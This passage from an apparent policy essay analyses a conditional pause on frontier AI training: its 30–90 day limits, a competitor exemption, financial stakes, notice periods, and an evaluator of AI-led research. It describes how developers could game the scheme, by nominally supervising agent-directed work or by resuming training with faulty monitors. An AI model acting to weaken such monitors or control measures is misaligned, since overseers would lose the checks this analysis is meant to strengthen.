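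The 30-day pause limits how far a developer falls behind. Under the earlier assumption that half of a developer's original pace comes from hardware, the setback is about two weeks before acceleration, or about three weeks once the overall pace has doubled. A leader a few months ahead would stay in front even if nobody else paused. If both extensions applied, the setback would be about six weeks before acceleration, or nearly ten once the pace has doubled. The competitor condition guards against losing that much to a rival that carries on, but it also lets one determined rival limit the pause to 30 days.

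A company with annual revenue of $60 billion would put $3 billion at stake. That might not be enough after AI research has sped up greatly, when a few weeks could be worth more than $3 billion. The notice period may matter more, because it would prevent the developer from withdrawing the promise just as the trigger approached. Anthropic published and applied its February revision on the same day. But a company whose board expected to need an exit could give notice early. The trustee would also need a contract that the developer could not cancel at will.

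Le Pogam's worry about officials applies less here, since the judge can impose at most 90 days and cannot choose which companies to cover. The judge would still have considerable power to decide what counts as AI-led research. Staff could lower the reported amount of AI-led research by nominally supervising work that agents directed, so the evaluator would have to examine samples of the work and interview the people involved. The evaluator could also be too friendly to the company that gave it access. A public agency could reduce that risk by choosing the evaluator and paying it from a levy on all developers.

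The exit condition gives the public a way to judge the pause, even if the trigger was a false alarm. But if the monitors still fail the test after 90 days, the developer may resume training with monitors it knows are faulty. Removing the time limit would prevent that, but it would turn a small promise into an open-ended one, which a developer would be much more likely to refuse or abandon. A government with the power to block training could take over when the 90 days run out.

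Lifland's objection still applies, because a pause of 30 to 90 days followed by 60-day waits would gain only months, and he thinks the problem needs years. But the clause could show whether a developer stops when it promised to, and any lead the developer lost by pausing would be small enough to recover.
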